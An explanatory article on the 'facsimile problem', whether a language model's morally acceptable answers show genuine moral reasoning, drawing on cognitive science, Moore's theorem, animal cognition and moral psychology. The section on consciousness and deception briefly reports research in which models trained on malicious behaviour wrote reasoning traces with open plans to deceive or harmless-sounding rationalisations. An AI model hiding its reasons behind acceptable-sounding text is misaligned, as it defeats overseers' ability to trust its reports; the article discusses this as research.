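# The facsimile problem: can a language model's outputs show whether it reasons morally?

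## What is the facsimile problem?

The facsimile problem is the difficulty of telling from a language model's answer whether the model reached it by moral reasoning. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can reach a morally acceptable answer by weighing what matters in the case, but it can also produce the same words by some other process. The philosopher Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, named the problem in a February 2026 *Nature* article on how to evaluate the moral competence of language models.

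IBM's *The AI ethics illusion* includes the question of whether it is acceptable to lie to a coworker to avoid embarrassment. Two systems could give word-for-word identical answers to this question but produce them differently. The first identifies the relevant considerations, which are that the coworker would act on a false belief and would trust the liar less on finding out, while the embarrassment would soon pass. It compares these, concludes that the lie is wrong, and gently recommends telling the truth. The second has a large stock of text about honesty at work, in which questions phrased like this one usually come before a gentle recommendation to tell the truth, so it produces that recommendation.

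In a variation on this case, the coworkers are rehearsing a negotiation. Each has agreed that the other may bluff, and one of them bluffs to avoid an embarrassing loss. The system that weighs considerations now also weighs consent, and its answer changes. The system that matches text may react to "lie", "coworker" and "embarrassment" as before and recommend honesty. But if its stock of text includes enough about bluffing, it will get this case right too, and an observer still won't be able to tell from the answers which system is which.

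The *verdict* is the moral judgment an answer delivers, such as "permissible" or "wrong", and the *mechanism* is the internal causal process that turns an input into an output. The two imagined systems reach the same verdict on the original question through different mechanisms. A *morally relevant consideration* is a feature of a case that bears on what ought to be done, such as harm or consent. *Moral performance* means producing morally appropriate outputs, and *moral competence* means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of Haas's co-author Joshua May's university, gives this distinction in nearly the same words. A *facsimile* is a process that yields the outputs of moral reasoning much of the time without being structured like it. OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish news account of the article,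 compares this to a student who earns a mark by copying a neighbour's correct exam answer without knowing the subject.

The contrast between competence and performance comes from linguistics. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, trace it to Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Researchers often explain people's good performance by their competence, but explaining a language model's performance the same way requires a separate argument.

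Accounts of the *Nature* article describe the problem in slightly different ways. Freire and colleagues describe it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning or reproducing patterns from its training data. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) describe it as a structural problem, because nothing about how language models are built guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer appears to express. The structural version is broader, since a system could compute an answer to a new case without copying anything and still use a shortcut that ignores harm and consent.

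Studies also define "moral competence" differently. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) had already criticized tests for concentrating on predicting verdicts and neglecting reasoning, but they defined moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. A good enough facsimile could meet that definition but not the one from Haas and colleagues, which counts the basis of an answer as part of competence.

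### How a language model produces an answer

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token* in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives an example with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. After "The quick brown fox", "jumps" should be the most probable token, and after "The quick brown fox jumps", "over" should be. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that real sentences become more probable. To write an answer, the model selects a token, adds it to the text, and repeats.

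In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of books, websites and academic writing. A good deal of this text concerns fairness, responsibility and harm. Developers then usually train the model on examples of instructions and good responses, so that it answers questions instead of continuing them.

The next stage is *preference training*. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes its common form. People rank a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score outputs as those people would. The language model then produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. Some versions use AI raters instead of people. A rater who reads an answer about the lying coworker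 sees only the text, not the process that produced it.

Many current models also write a *reasoning trace*, text before the final answer that often reads like someone thinking a case through. The model generates these tokens in the same way as the rest of its output. The trace gives an observer more output to examine, but experiments are needed to show whether it records the steps that determined the verdict.

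### The problem as an argument

Set out in steps, the reasoning is short.

1. A model gives morally acceptable answers to the questions its evaluators have put to it.
2. More than one mechanism could have produced those answers, and at least one of the candidates is a facsimile.
3. The candidate mechanisms would give different answers to some other questions.
4. So the answers alone do not entitle anyone to attribute moral competence to the model.

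The evidence that models give good answers is strong, at least for short written cases. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) revisited MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers had written checklists of the points a good analysis should cover. In the original study, the best models' free-form answers satisfied roughly 60 to 75% of those checklists, which looked mediocre. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the checklists themselves. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the lists from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 83.6 to 89.0% of what the philosophers had listed.

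Four much smaller models did almost as well, at 81.2 to 86.2%. Knowledge of what people count as morally relevant is evidently widespread among language models, even weak ones. But if a model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) can list most of the considerations, listing them is weak evidence that the model weighs them. The same small models scored only 53.5 to 58.4% when they had to write a free-form analysis. Zhu and Lazar think sceptics have overstated the empirical case against models' moral reasoning, but they leave open how performance relates to genuine competence.

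Several mechanisms could produce such answers, because training only loosely constrains how a model arrives at them. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, observe that nothing in the goal of predicting a probable next token requires a model to weigh the values at stake. Some scholars go further, such as the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone, who told IBM that what people are seeing in these systems "is not moral reasoning", since the systems generate the most plausible continuation of a prompt. That does not follow from how they are trained, because the training goal determines which outputs are rewarded but not how the model produces them. Weighing the considerations in a case might be a rather good way to predict what a thoughtful writer would say about it. The facsimile problem is a claim about missing evidence, and it is compatible with models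 reasoning morally or not. May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, but he told UAB Reporter that future ones might.

Asking the model for its reasons makes the test more demanding but does not solve this problem. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two tasks that evaluators often conflate. One is to predict the distribution of judgments that a given population would make about a question. The other is to produce a judgment and a justification that validly derives it from the principles of some moral theory, applied to the relevant features of the case. A model may match public opinion without giving a valid argument, or argue validly from a theory whose conclusions most people reject. Success at both tasks would be impressive, but evaluators would still have only the model's outputs to judge by.

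The problem matters in practice because of the step about other questions. A facsimile agrees with a competent reasoner often but not always, and it may differ on cases that no evaluator thought to include. A process that agreed on every possible input would be reliable in use, whether or not philosophers counted it as moral reasoning.

The conclusion is also limited, because it concerns only answers and allows them to count against competence. Suppose a model judges act A worse than act B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. No ranking by wrongness fits those choices, so Wasson and colleagues argue that nobody may credit the model with having ranked the acts. Consistent choices are weaker evidence that a model has ranked acts by wrongness, because a process with no moral content could also produce a consistent ranking.

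### Reasons for caring about the difference

One reason the difference matters is that it affects how well we can predict a model's behavior in new cases. Haas and colleagues, quoted in UAB Reporter, argue that evidence of moral competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". Someone who wants a model to help allocate organs for transplant cannot check its answer to every patient's circumstances in advance. A good record gives them some reason to expect sensible answers about the next patient if the model responds to the considerations that matter, but much less if it responds to the phrasing of the case notes. The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a related point about agents, which are models that take actions through software tools. As agents become more capable, they will meet far more kinds of situation than anyone could write rules for, and Lazar argues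 in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that trust is hardest to justify in situations unlike those in training.

Current models give some cause for this worry. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a developing chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario, keeping every morally relevant fact and every number the same, and ran each version many times. In the most extreme case, rewording alone changed how often a model took a particular action by 99 percentage points. None of the nine models behaved coherently across all three jobs, and doing well in one job did not predict doing well in another.

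The argument from prediction has limits. A hospital that uses a model for the same forty routine questions can test all forty, in many wordings, and may reasonably care little about the mechanism. Answering well also does not guarantee good conduct. Lazar distinguishes the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and notes that either can occur without the other, as happens in people.

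Public trust is another reason. Kierans and colleagues note that people already turn to language models for moral advice, and May says that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. This trust is based on how the answers read. Haas and colleagues hold that, for the trust to be warranted, people need to be shown how and why a model responds to a moral case as it does. Henselmans and colleagues similarly treat moral competence as necessary for the public trust that legitimate deployment requires. People could widely trust a model that deserves it without being able to know that it does.

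The remaining reason concerns what people can truthfully say about these systems. Researchers have begun to credit models with moral expertise because the models give plausible advice. May objects: "The language of 'moral expertise' presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for." Calling models experts also has practical effects, since people defer to experts and check their work less.

Haas and colleagues discuss two related difficulties alongside the facsimile problem: many considerations can bear on a single case, and moral norms vary between cultures.

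### Consciousness and deception

Whether a model reasons morally is a different question from whether it is conscious (has any subjective experience). Freire and colleagues distinguish moral competence from moral agency (acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility for one's conduct) and moral status (being an entity that others can wrong or harm). Haas and colleagues define a system as morally competent if considerations such as harm and consent produce its answers in the right way, a definition that does not mention experience. Consciousness does not guarantee reasoning either, since a student who copies answers in an exam is conscious but has not worked them out. Some philosophers, known as sentimentalists, tie moral judgment to feeling, so for them the two questions are connected. Lazar suggests that moral competence in a system without feelings might be a counterexample to sentimentalism.

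Deception is easier to confuse with the facsimile problem, because in both cases acceptable words come out of a process that nobody has seen. The OKDIARIO headline compares a language model to a perfect actor who feigns moral reasoning. This is misleading because an actor knows the difference between the part and the person, whereas a facsimile involves no intention to mislead. A deceptive system produces acceptable answers because they serve some further aim, and it may identify the morally relevant considerations very accurately to do so. Henselmans and colleagues cite some evidence of such behaviour from experiments on reasoning models that researchers had deliberately trained on narrow kinds of malicious behaviour. Some of the resulting traces contained open plans to deceive, and others contained harmless-sounding rationalisations. An evaluator who ruled out deception in a model would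 therefore know that it was not hiding its reasons, but not whether moral considerations had produced its answers.

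## Why does behaviour not reveal the mechanism behind it?

Psychologists, engineers and animal researchers inferred hidden processes from outputs long before language models existed. They have worked out fairly precisely when that inference fails and what can make it reliable.

Two mechanisms are *observationally equivalent* on a finite set of tested inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. If the set contains only the question about lying to a coworker, the system that weighs considerations and the system that matches text are observationally equivalent on it. If the rehearsed negotiation is added, their outputs may or may not differ.

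Many different mechanisms can fit the same test answers unless something restricts the candidates beforehand. Suppose a job raises exactly 100 yes-or-no moral questions and evaluators have tested a model on 80 of them. A mechanism that fits all 80 answers can still answer the other 20 in any combination, which leaves 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible patterns. Each further test halves that number. But real users aren't limited to 100 questions. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but no test could cover a noticeable share of even the sensible ones.

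To conclude anything about untested cases, an evaluator has to assume something about the mechanism, for example that it gives similar answers to similar cases. The rewording experiments by Libert and colleagues showed that this assumption can be false.

Different procedures can produce the same answers, so even a complete set of answers would not show which procedure produced them. Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. The first five results suggest that it simply returns its input. The rule (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n fits all six, because the product is zero up to 5 and 120 at 6, and it correctly predicts 727 for the input 7. The programmer then explains that the last step of the program adds 2n − n, where the rule adds n. The program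 therefore goes through different steps from the rule but gives the same result for every input, so its outputs cannot reveal the difference.

Flanagan was inclined to accept both versions as explanations. Buller objects that they are incompatible hypotheses about what happens between input and output, and points out that if one procedure can compute a function, indefinitely many can. Flanagan's tolerance is reasonable for someone who only uses the computer, since computing 2n − n will never produce a wrong answer. But mistaking the long rule for "return the input" is dangerous, because a hospital that did so would get a wrong answer for the sixth patient.

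### Moore's theorem

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs, without opening it. A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. Each input moves it from one state to another, and its output depends on its state. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results in that experiment, even though a further experiment could tell the two apart.

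Two different mechanisms can behave identically throughout a test. Suppose two boxes each have one button and one lamp. Box A's lamp never lights, so A needs only one state. Box B has four states in a row. It starts in state 1, each press moves it to the next state, and its lamp lights at state 4 and stays on. Both lamps are dark after two presses, and a third press reveals the difference. But a tester who stops after three presses can't tell box A from a similar box with five states, which would light on the fourth press. A tester who stops after a thousand presses can't tell A from a box with 1,002 states, and the same problem arises for any finite number of presses.

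If we know the maximum number of states a machine can have, a finite set of tests can show how it will always behave. Suppose a box with one button and a lamp has at most four states. Three presses either take it through all four or return it to one it has already visited, so if the lamp has stayed dark throughout, it will never light. More generally, if two machines with at most n states each are restarted before every trial and produce the same outputs for every sequence of 2n − 1 inputs, they will do so for sequences of any length.

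The theorem's guarantee is often useless in practice. A combination lock with two buttons and 100 states can require one particular sequence of 99 presses, out of about 6 × 10^29 possible sequences. A language model also has finitely many internal states, but too many for the theorem to help an evaluator.

Even with a known limit on the number of states, part of the mechanism stays hidden. Box C switches between two states at every press, with the lamp dark in both. Unlike A, it therefore tracks whether the number of presses is odd or even. A tester who knows that neither box has more than two states can establish that both lamps will stay dark, but no amount of pressing will show which box does this tracking.

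### One at a time, or all at once

Psychologists have had the same difficulty studying people. In 1966 Saul Sternberg showed people lists of one to six digits and then asked whether a new digit had been on the list. Each extra digit on the list added about the same amount to the response time. Sternberg concluded that people compare the new digit with the memorised ones one at a time, which psychologists call serial processing. If people compared them all at once, in parallel, a longer list would seemingly take no extra time.

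*Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (Townsend, 1990) explains why the conclusion doesn't follow. The case of two digits shows how close the mimicry can be. Suppose both comparisons run in parallel, each at rate v, meaning that an unfinished comparison has the same chance of finishing in the next instant however long it has run. The probability that one comparison is still unfinished after t seconds is e^(−vt). If the comparisons are independent, the probability that both are unfinished is e^(−vt) × e^(−vt) = e^(−2vt). The wait for the first completion therefore has the same distribution as the wait for a single process with rate 2v. The remaining comparison then finishes at rate v, because the time it has already run makes no difference.

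Now suppose the person makes the comparisons one at a time, in random order, at rate 2v and then at rate v. With v = 1 per second, both processes average 0.5 seconds to the first completion and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 seconds to the second. The full distributions of times also match, so repeating the experiment thousands of times would not distinguish the two processes.

The serial version looks contrived because the person makes the first comparison quickly and the second slowly. An investigator might reasonably assume that every step of a serial process takes the same time on average. A serial process that takes 1.5 seconds for two digits would then finish the first after 0.75 seconds, while the parallel process would finish it after 0.5. But most experiments record only the final response, so they don't detect this difference.

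A parallel search could also produce the straight line in Sternberg's data. If the search has a fixed capacity of one comparison per second, shared equally among the unfinished digits, then with four digits each comparison runs at a quarter of the full rate. The four rates add up to one comparison per second, so the first completion still takes a second on average. The remaining three digits then share the capacity, and the next completion takes another second on average. Four digits therefore take an average of four seconds and six take six, as in a serial search. Sternberg did rule out a parallel process with unlimited capacity, for which the average times for one to four digits would be 1, 1.5, 1.83 and 2.08 seconds, a curve that flattens.

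In *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011) call the two kinds of model "shockingly hard to tell apart" by experiment, but Townsend's 1990 article describes six methods for separating them.

One method uses displays in which every item is a target, so the person can answer as soon as they find one. Parallel processing should get faster as the number of targets grows, because more comparisons run at once and any of them can finish first. Serial processing should take the same time, because the first item examined is always a target. Results have mostly favoured parallel processing. However, the method assumes that a serial process does not process its first item faster when more items are waiting, and the mimic with rates 2v and v violates that assumption.

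Another method limits the time available. Five items appear either together for 200 milliseconds or one after another for 200 milliseconds each. A serial process has only about 40 milliseconds per item when they appear together, so accuracy should fall, whereas a parallel process has the full 200 milliseconds for each item in both conditions. People did about equally well in both, which again favours parallel processing, provided that showing the items one after another doesn't itself disturb a serial process.

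Townsend expects the results of such tests to apply only to the kind of task tested. In one series of matching experiments, people seemed forced to process complex patterns serially but able to process simple ones in parallel. The same caution applies to moral questions, since a system might weigh considerations in simple cases and use a shortcut in complicated ones, or the reverse.

Some psychologists have defended the serial reading as simpler. Townsend replies that simplicity is hard to measure and that a convention of calling a process serial soon becomes accepted as fact. Buller also warns against choosing the more efficient procedure, because brains may be inefficient. The warning is sound, but his example takes serial scanning for granted. In Sternberg's data, response times did not depend on where in the list the matching digit stood, which suggests to Buller that people keep scanning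 after they have found it. A process that compared all the digits at once, at equal rates, would also show no effect of position, and it need not waste any effort. Buller's example therefore infers a mechanism from behaviour that a different mechanism could also produce.

### Levels of explanation

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system: what it computes and why, which representations and steps it uses, and what physical machinery carries them out. A cash register, for example, computes sums, but it may use decimal or binary digits and run on gears or microchips. Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, notes that the cognitive scientists Allen Newell, Zenon Pylyshyn and John Anderson each proposed parallel schemes. The facsimile problem arises mainly at the level of representations and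 steps, because the two systems that advise against lying to a coworker give the same answer and could run on the same chips, yet differ in how they reach it.

Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, calls two systems *weakly equivalent* if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same algorithm, data structures and basic operations. Buller defines strong equivalence more formally. Two procedures are strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent and every intermediate state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other, with the same transitions between corresponding states.

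Behavioural tests check for weak equivalence, which means giving the same outputs for the same inputs, and only on the inputs tried. Moral competence requires more, because it depends on the basis of an answer, but it doesn't require strong equivalence with a human being, which would mean reaching the answer by the same process. Morally relevant considerations could produce a model's answers through steps that no person goes through.

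### The argument about mental images

Psychologists in the 1970s disagreed about what the mind stores when people picture something. Some thought it stores something like a picture, an array of points in space. Others thought it stores propositions, abstract descriptions such as "the knight attacks the king". Experiments seemed to favour pictures. In 1973, Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard found that the further a letter is tilted, the longer people take to judge whether it is normal or mirror-reversed, as though they were turning a picture upright.

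Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that no behavioural result could settle which kind of representation underlies mental imagery. An experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that operate on it, because a representation produces no behaviour by itself. Let E be the process that encodes a stimulus S as an internal representation, T the process that transforms it, and D the process that turns the result into a response. The response is then D(T(E(S))).

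Suppose that this model uses pictures. Now take a translation f that assigns a different set of propositions to every picture, so that no distinction disappears, and that a computation can reverse. The reverse translation is f⁻¹. Anderson builds a propositional rival out of three new processes, each applied from right to left:

- E* = f E
- T* = f T f⁻¹
- D* = D f⁻¹

The rival model's response is D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E(S). Each f⁻¹ cancels the f next to it, which leaves D(T(E(S))), the picture model's response. The rival also has a matching step for every step of the picture model, so if matching steps take equal time, it predicts the same response times.

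Anderson uses the tilted letter to show that the rival propositional model can rotate a letter without the cumbersome process of translating its propositions into a picture, turning the picture and translating back. In the picture model, a letter is a grid of ones and zeros that rotates by a small angle at each step. In the propositional model, a letter is a list of line segments with their lengths, the angles between them and the direction of the main axis. Each step of the rotation then only requires a small change to the entries for direction. Anderson considers changing a number by small steps no more arbitrary than turning a picture by small steps.

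On Anderson's account, theories of the mind can still be tested, because most models fit the data badly and an experiment that refutes one model also refutes every model equivalent to it. Anderson also hoped that comparing theories for simplicity might show whether people have one code or two, but thought that only decisive physiological data could establish what a code is like.

One of the immediate replies, *Distinguishing theories of representation* (Hayes-Roth, 1978), argued that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions, because the states of rival theories need not map one-to-one onto each other, and because differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. For instance, a format that discards detail will produce errors that a complete format would not. Anderson had already made preserving distinctions a condition of the theorem, so this part of the dispute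 is about how often real rival theories meet that condition.

Pylyshyn attacked the idea of behaviour that the argument relies on. Two theories may predict the same response times, but if one simply calculates the time from an equation while the other derives it from the number of operations performed, psychologists will prefer the second. That is true, but it doesn't decide the case of the tilted letter, where both models perform one small operation per step. Pylyshyn's stronger point is that nobody can list all possible evidence in advance, so the fact that two theories fit everything observed so far doesn't show that they always will. Anderson had also said that nobody could decide whether processing is serial or parallel, but twelve years later Townsend listed methods for deciding it.

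Anderson's rival model is also more like the original than a facsimile is like a reasoner. Its states correspond one to one with those of the picture model and occur in the same order, so the two models are strongly equivalent by Buller's definition. Only the format differs, and Anderson agreed that the distinction then becomes almost meaningless. A language model might likewise represent harm and consent in a form nobody would recognise, and those considerations could still drive its verdicts. But nothing in the text-matching system from the coworker example corresponds to consent, so it isn't a translation of the system that weighs consent, and some case ought to reveal the difference.

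Anderson had been unimpressed by findings that the right half of the brain does better at spatial tasks, because it could store propositions about visual matters as easily as pictures. Later physiological evidence came much closer to what Anderson had asked for. Kosslyn (1994) describes an experiment in which people did the same task with large and small imagined objects, and brain activity was concentrated in different places for each. Kosslyn also reports activity during imagery in the medial occipital cortex, which contains a map of the visual field. A supporter of the propositional account could still reply that the map is active but not used to perform the task. Answering that objection would require an experiment that disrupts the map.

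### Reading minds or reading behaviour

The rival accounts in the debate about chimpanzees differ over what the animal understands. In 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues published an experiment in which a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee competed for two pieces of food. Both could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant animal. Subordinates, which usually lose such contests, went for the hidden piece more often than the visible one.

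A subordinate chimpanzee that avoids food its rival can see may be working out what the rival sees, or it may have learned to avoid food when a dominant animal has had a clear line of sight to it. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that the results do not support the first explanation over the second, simpler-sounding one. The difficulty is general, because a chimpanzee can learn about a rival's mind only from what the rival does and where it is facing. A mind-reading chimpanzee must therefore rely on those cues as well. If the cues lead to a choice, adding the thought "it can see the food" between cue and choice does not change any prediction.

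Further experiments of the same design don't help much. If subordinates also take account of whether the rival was present when someone hid the food, Povinelli and Vonk can extend the behavioural rule to include that. A long list of special rules begins to look less plausible than a single idea about seeing, but the experiments can't rule out their position as long as an outward cue could explain each result.

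A better design removes the cue. Cecilia Heyes suggested letting chimpanzees try two blindfolds, one of which they could see through, and then testing how they treated others who wore them. In 2019, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported a related experiment with great apes. The apes first explored a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Up close, it was transparent for some apes and opaque for others. All the apes then watched a film in which an actor went behind such a barrier while an object was moved. Those that had experienced the barrier as opaque tended to look towards the place where the actor would wrongly expect the object to be.

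Every ape saw the same film, so a rule about visible lines of sight cannot explain why they looked in different places. The apes may still have had no idea of seeing. One that could not respond to events through the barrier may have expected others not to respond either. But the experiment left fewer alternative explanations than there were in 2000, because it varied something the earlier tests had kept constant.

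### How researchers narrow the candidates

Cognitive scientists use response times more than any other evidence. If a hypothesis implies that some problems require more steps than others, those problems should take longer. This assumes that a given kind of step takes roughly the same time whenever it occurs. Buller argues that this assumption commits cognitive science to the strong claim that each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state. If quite different brain processes could carry out the same step on different occasions, there would be no reason to expect the step to take the same time. Response times are also of little use with language models, which do about the same amount of computation for each token whether the question is easy or hard.

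Errors can reveal more about a child's method than correct answers do. Some children learning subtraction take the smaller digit from the larger in every column. They correctly answer 26 to 58 − 32, but they also answer 26 to 52 − 38, which is 14. On problems that need no borrowing, they give the same answers as children who understand subtraction, however many such problems a teacher sets. A few problems that need borrowing expose the faulty rule, because the wrong answers are exactly those the rule produces. This inference assumes that the same procedure produces both the errors and the correct answers, so a slip by a tired child shows little about the child's usual method.

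Brain damage sometimes separates abilities that always appear together in healthy people. One patient may lose the ability to learn new facts but still learn new motor skills, while another has the opposite problem. Researchers call this a double dissociation and take it as evidence that the two abilities depend on at least partly separate mechanisms. They have to assume that the damage left the rest of the brain working as before, but a brain may reorganise after an injury. Anderson's complaint about the two halves of the brain also applies here, because a dissociation can show that a system has separate parts without showing how either part represents anything.

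An *intervention* deliberately changes one part of a system to see what else changes. Some of the methods Townsend describes intervene from outside. An experimenter varies two factors, such as the brightness of two groups of items, each of which should slow down only one part of the process. The two delays add up in a serial process, but in a parallel process that must finish both parts before responding, they overlap, so the combined delay is smaller than their sum. The method depends on each factor affecting only its intended part. Engineers can intervene much more freely inside a neural network than inside a brain, although more than one explanation may still fit what they find.

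Pylyshyn proposes changing a system's beliefs to see whether a regularity in its behaviour changes too. Red and yellow light mix to orange whatever the viewer thinks about colour. Pylyshyn regularly travels to conferences that invite him, but he would not go if someone persuaded him, even falsely, that the conference was cancelled. He calls a regularity *cognitively penetrable* if it changes in a way that makes sense given a change in beliefs or goals. Such a regularity depends on what the system represents, so it can't be a fixed feature of its machinery. The coworkers' agreement to bluff is a test of this kind, since it changes one belief and leaves the lie in place. If the system's verdict changes accordingly, that is evidence that it has registered the consent, unless its training text supplied both answers.

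Facts from outside the experiment can also rule out candidate mechanisms. People recognise a familiar object in roughly half a second, and a nerve cell takes a few milliseconds to respond, so no process that needs thousands of such responses in sequence can explain recognition. Similarly, no language model could store a separate answer for each of 10^90 prompts, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That rules out the crudest facsimile, a complete table of questions and answers, but not a compact shortcut that reacts to phrasing. Such arguments depend on their factual assumptions, and the one about nerve cells would fail if much of the computation happened inside single cells.

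Townsend recommends using several methods together because each has a different weak point. More than one proposed mechanism may still fit all the results, but those that remain can be wrong about less. Researchers who study how people make moral judgments depend on the same kinds of evidence.

### When success misleads, and when failure does

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse did well only when it could see a questioner who knew the answer. These questioners unknowingly made tiny movements as the taps approached the right number, and the horse stopped when it saw them. It gave correct answers without doing arithmetic. More questions from people who knew the answers would have produced more correct responses without showing how the horse arrived at them.

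Failure can also mislead, by hiding an ability that is there. Chomsky distinguished competence from performance partly for this reason. English speakers lose track of a sentence like "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" because they have to keep several unfinished clauses in memory. Yet the sentence follows the rules of their grammar, and many can work it out with a pencil and some time. An unsuitable test may similarly have hidden chimpanzees' ability to understand what others see. In experiments published by Povinelli and Timothy Eddy in 1996, chimpanzees begged for food from a person with a bucket over their head about as readily as from a person who could see them. Hare and colleagues suspected that begging from helpful humans was the wrong situation, since chimpanzees more often have to compete for food. This was one reason they tested chimpanzees against a rival.

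Language models show the same gap between tasks. The small models that Zhu and Lazar tested did much better at listing considerations than at writing an analysis, so anyone who read only the analyses would have underestimated how well the models could identify considerations. A model might also weigh harm correctly and still recommend a dangerous dose because it has the wrong figure for the drug.

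Appeals to hidden competence can excuse any failure unless they are tested. If an obstacle caused the failure, performance should recover once the obstacle is removed. The pencil provides this test for the sentence about the rat. For the dangerous dose, an evaluator can supply the correct figure and ask again. If the model now warns against the dose, its mistake was probably factual. If it still recommends the dose, the evaluator can no longer cite a factual error as a reason to credit it with weighing the harm.

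## How far can moral reasoning be inferred from people's judgments?

Much of what psychologists know about how people make moral judgments comes from *sacrificial dilemmas*, stories in which someone can save several people by killing or harming one. In the footbridge case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the reader pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Psychologists call "push" the utilitarian answer, after the theory that we should bring about the greatest total welfare, counting everyone equally. They call "don't push" deontological, after theories on which some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results.

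These labels describe verdicts, though many researchers also took them to describe the reasons behind them. On that reading, someone who would push the stranger cares about the greater good. But a person might also say "push" because killing a stranger doesn't trouble them much.

### Who approves of the sacrifice

Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, tested the usual reading in four online studies, with 194, 283, 190 and 232 American participants. Participants judged dilemmas like the footbridge case and answered other questions that should reveal whether they were concerned for the greater good. The table gives some of the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship.

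| Measure | Correlation with approving the sacrifice |
|---|---|
| Psychopathic traits (study 1) | 0.29 |
| Leniency about dishonest business conduct, such as padding an expense account (study 1) | 0.25 |
| Agreement that only self-interested action is rational (study 2) | 0.16 |
| Amount of an imagined $100 bonus given to charity (study 2) | −0.12 |
| Identification with all of humanity (study 2) | −0.10 |
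| Belief in duties to distant strangers and future generations (study 3) | 0.01 |

If approval expressed impartial concern, the last three figures should have been clearly positive. One possible explanation for why they weren't is that some participants cared about distant strangers but doubted that aid works. The fourth study therefore used stories that stated which choice would do more good, such as saving several children abroad instead of one at home. People who approved of the sacrifice were still no more likely to favour the impartial choice. Participants in the second study also approved of killing more often when it would save their own life as well as other people's, which should make no difference to someone who counts everyone equally.

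But the links with callousness are weak. A correlation of 0.29 means psychopathic traits account for about 8% of the variation in approval, and in the third study they had no association with it. The measures of concern had problems too. When participants in the fourth study could give away part of a real bonus of up to a dollar, their donations were unrelated to either kind of judgment, and 41% gave nothing. The studies are good evidence that approving of the sacrifice is a poor sign of impartial concern, but they don't show that most people who approve are callous.

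In *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* (2018), Paul Conway, Joshua Greene and colleagues objected that Kahane's team had used a different definition of utilitarian judgment. They also found that, among 273 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, those who held that results determine what is right approved of sacrificial harm more often than those who held other theories. This shows that a concern for outcomes can lead people to approve, but not that it usually does. Conway makes the same point in an exchange with Kahane in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, where both agree that it would be a mistake to infer that laypeople approve for the reasons philosophers do.

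### Process dissociation

A single answer to a standard dilemma reflects both how much a person cares about outcomes and how much they object to causing harm. In *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, Conway and Gawronski (2013) estimated these separately with *process dissociation*, a method psychologists first developed to study memory.

Each dilemma has two versions. In the *incongruent* version, causing harm leads to the better outcome, so concern for outcomes favours it and the norm against harm opposes it. In the *congruent* version, the harm achieves too little to be worthwhile, so both oppose it. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* describes a pair in which townspeople are hiding from soldiers and a baby is about to cry. If the soldiers find the townspeople, they will murder them in the incongruent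 version and force them to do hard labour in the congruent version. In both versions, participants judge whether it is appropriate to smother the baby.

Let U be the probability that outcomes determine a person's answer. Let D be the probability that the person rejects the harm when outcomes do not determine the answer. Then:

- P(reject harm, congruent) = U + (1 − U)D
- P(reject harm, incongruent) = (1 − U)D

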